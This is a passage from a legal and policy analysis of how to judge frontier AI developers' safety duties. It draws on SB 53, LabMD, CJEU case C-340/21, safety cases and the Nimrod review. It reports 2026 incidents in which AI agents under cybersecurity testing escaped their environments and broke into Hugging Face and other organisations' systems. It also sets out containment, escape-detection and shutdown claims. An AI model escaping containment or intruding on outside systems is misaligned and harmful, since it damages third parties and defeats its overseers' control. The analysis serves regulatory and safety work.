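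OpenAI's belief about autonomy is no defence if its reading is wrong. If the reading is right, the case depends on whether the model really lacked autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and expert judgement. But under SB 53 the Attorney General would have to prove a violation, so the uncertainty helps OpenAI. It would count against OpenAI under a law that made developers prove their safeguards adequate.

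A legislature could borrow the contract-law rule that an ambiguous promise is interpreted against whoever wrote it. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, though some would respond by promising less. Courts may also be reluctant to penalise a developer for breaking a promise whose meaning was uncertain. A regulator could instead publish a binding interpretation and penalise only later breaches, which would be fairer but would leave the disputed release unpunished.

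### Reasonable security in two courts

Plans don't settle what counts as adequate, but courts have had to decide this in data protection cases. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), an American appeals court considered the case of a medical testing laboratory where file-sharing software had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had alleged that LabMD's data security was inadequate and had ordered the company to set up a reasonably designed security programme (Tjoflat, 2018).

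The court assumed for the sake of argument that the company's poor security was an unfair practice, but still vacated the order, according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The order required the company to rebuild its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without telling it to stop any particular practice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains that the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence of a violation to enforce the order, and the court thought the standard was too vague for the FTC to provide it.

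The ruling concerned an order to one company, with penalties for disobeying it. A duty of reasonable security is still enforceable, because a court can decide that past conduct was unreasonable. But a regulator should make the remedy more specific than the duty. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) predicted that the FTC might have to tailor its orders to the deficiencies it found, and from 2019 its orders named more safeguards, such as encryption and staff training. An AI regulator that found a developer's test machines poorly isolated should order the developer to block their outgoing connections by a certain date, rather than to "maintain reasonable containment".

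In case C-340/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice considered whether a data breach itself shows that security was inadequate under the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The question came from the Bulgarian courts. Attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax authority in 2019 and published data on more than six million people, one of whom sued for about €510.

The Court held that it did not, because the GDPR requires companies and authorities to manage the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. But the tax authority had to prove that its measures were appropriate. A national court must examine the measures themselves and how the authority applied them, and cannot treat an expert report as always necessary or always sufficient. Even if criminals caused the damage, the data holder escapes liability only if it shows that it was in no way responsible for the event.

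This division of the burden suits frontier AI. An attack alone would not put a careful developer in breach, but a developer with no record of its tests would lose. The regulator would not have to reconstruct from outside how a model behaved months earlier. The main drawback is that a small developer might have good safeguards but poor records.

### How a safety case carries the burden, and how it misleads

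A developer that has to prove adequacy can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of frontier AI typically argue in these cases that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

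Suppose the developer of the model that finds software flaws wants to test how well it can attack a copy of a hospital network. It can hardly argue that the model is unable to break in, since the test exists to measure exactly that. The case therefore depends mainly on controls:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines cannot reach outside systems | A diagram of the network | Attempts to connect to the internet from those machines just before the test |
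| Staff would notice an escape within ten minutes | A written monitoring policy | An unannounced drill in which an employee imitates an escape |
| Staff could stop the model at once | A description of the shutdown procedure | A timed shutdown during a similar test |

A reviewer should look for evidence that would have come out differently if the claim were wrong. A diagram of how engineers meant to connect the machines is weak evidence, because it would look the same if somebody had left a connection open.

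A long case can also leave readers much too confident, even if they find each page convincing, because small doubts accumulate. If the case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A safety case can mislead badly, as Britain's military learned after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but had given its customer the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to people assuming that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and so documenting a conclusion they had already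 reached.

Regulators can counter this by having a separate team, with access to the same evidence, write the strongest case that the system is unsafe. They can also pick a few claims at random and repeat the tests behind them. As with release decisions under the EU code, the safety case should state when it would no longer hold, for example after a change to the test network.

### One incident, judged four ways

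In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had left the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's agent got out by exploiting a software vulnerability. The letter faults OpenAI for not confirming that its environment was isolated.

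Take a simplified version, in which a company tests an unreleased model on machines that it wrongly believes are isolated. The model enters another company's systems, and nobody is hurt. The verdict depends heavily on the wording of the duty:

| Form | Wording | Breached? |
|---|---|---|
| Named technique | Test the model's hacking ability before release | No, the company was carrying out that test |
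| Named technique | Run such tests only on isolated machines | Yes, whatever the company believed |
| Required result | Let no model enter an outside system without permission | Yes, however careful the company was |
| Required result | Release no model that completes more than one in a hundred intrusion tasks | No, the company had not released it |
| Safety plan | Follow the published plan | Yes if the plan promised a check before each test and nobody made it; probably not if it promised only to test "responsibly" |
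| Proportionality | Take safeguards proportionate to the danger | Probably, because a cheap check would have found the open connection |

Whether the check is proportionate depends on its cost. Suppose one test in 200 has an open connection that leads to $2 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000 per test. A check that costs $5,000 and finds nine in ten open connections prevents $9,000 of expected harm. The law would require this check even if it gave no extra weight to safety. The check might have missed the vulnerability in OpenAI's case, where monitoring would have mattered more.

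Fifteen American states have made this kind of adequacy argument. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of running the model "without reasonable controls or oversight" during a hack that lasted days. If the states are right that the company failed to confirm isolation, that failure is better evidence of inadequate controls than the escape is. A court following C-340/21 would ask what OpenAI had done beforehand, and the company would need records to answer.

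SB 53 did not even require the companies to report the incidents. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without injury, but only if it targets the developer's own controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's finding that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The amended RAISE Act has the same definition, so it would not have required reports either, had it been in force.

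The vetoed SB 1047 might have required developers to report near misses. It would have counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and required a report within 72 hours. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if no one is injured. A drafter who wants to learn from near misses should prefer the House bill's wording, perhaps with an exception for escapes that the developer stops before the model reaches an outside system.

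OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. That possibility is a reason to examine what monitoring would cost smaller developers, but the gap in the law exists whatever OpenAI's motive.

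### Does EU law reach a model under test?

The European Commission may be the first regulator to bring a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had briefed officials before the incidents became public.

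Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models that are still being tested. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape. A Commission official read the Act more broadly, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

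The lawyers' argument is strong for an unreleased model, because breaking into a computer doesn't put a model on the market. Article 55 gives the Commission better support, because its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks from a model's "development". People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That duty would mean little if it began only once a model was on sale. If a company was testing a model it had already released, the exclusion for activity before marketing would not seem to apply.

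Timing is another possible defence. The duties already applied, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, after the first incidents. The Commission's case would be stronger if it relied on what the companies did after that date, such as how they updated their risk assessments. Both companies have signed the EU safety code, so the Commission can also compare their conduct with their commitments under it.

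A drafter can avoid this dispute by making the exclusion depend on containment. Research could stay exempt while the model has no access to outside systems, and the duties to limit and report damage could begin as soon as the model gets such access. Researchers running harmless experiments would then have no extra paperwork.

### What each yardstick demands of the regulator

| Yardstick | Staff | Access | Powers |
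|---|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | Inspectors who can read logs and settings, and a small team to revise the list | Company records and ordinary customer accounts | Fine a company for a missing technique; amend the list quickly |
| The company's plan | Lawyers and AI specialists who can spot an empty promise | Unredacted plans, earlier versions, release records, employees | Send back vague plans; publish binding interpretations |
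| Adequacy | Engineers who can attack a model and take apart a safety case | The model with and without its safeguards, test logs, incident records | Require the company to prove adequacy; order specific repairs; stop a release |

Reading the plans takes fairly little work. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and at an hour per score, one person could assign all 780 in about 20 working weeks. Finding out whether companies follow their plans takes far more work, because outsiders can seldom see whether a promised review took place. Employees are often the best witnesses. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation, while the amended RAISE Act no longer has a section on whistleblowers.

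California's Attorney General can sue, but no state agency can raise the standard for frameworks. New York's office will be able to make rules, and large developers will pay its costs in proportional shares. This should protect its budget, though it will still have to compete with those developers for engineers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set up a nine-member board, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, to approve the state's guidance and audit rules.

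The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the powers needed to judge adequacy. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, including through the source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists advises the Office. According to Punto Informatico, the panel recommended the requests for information, which covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

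The size of the penalty determines how much a violation matters to a company. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which is about 53 minutes of sales for a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $300 million for the same developer. A regulator limited to the smaller figure has to rely on publicity or on counting each day or each model as a separate violation. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations.
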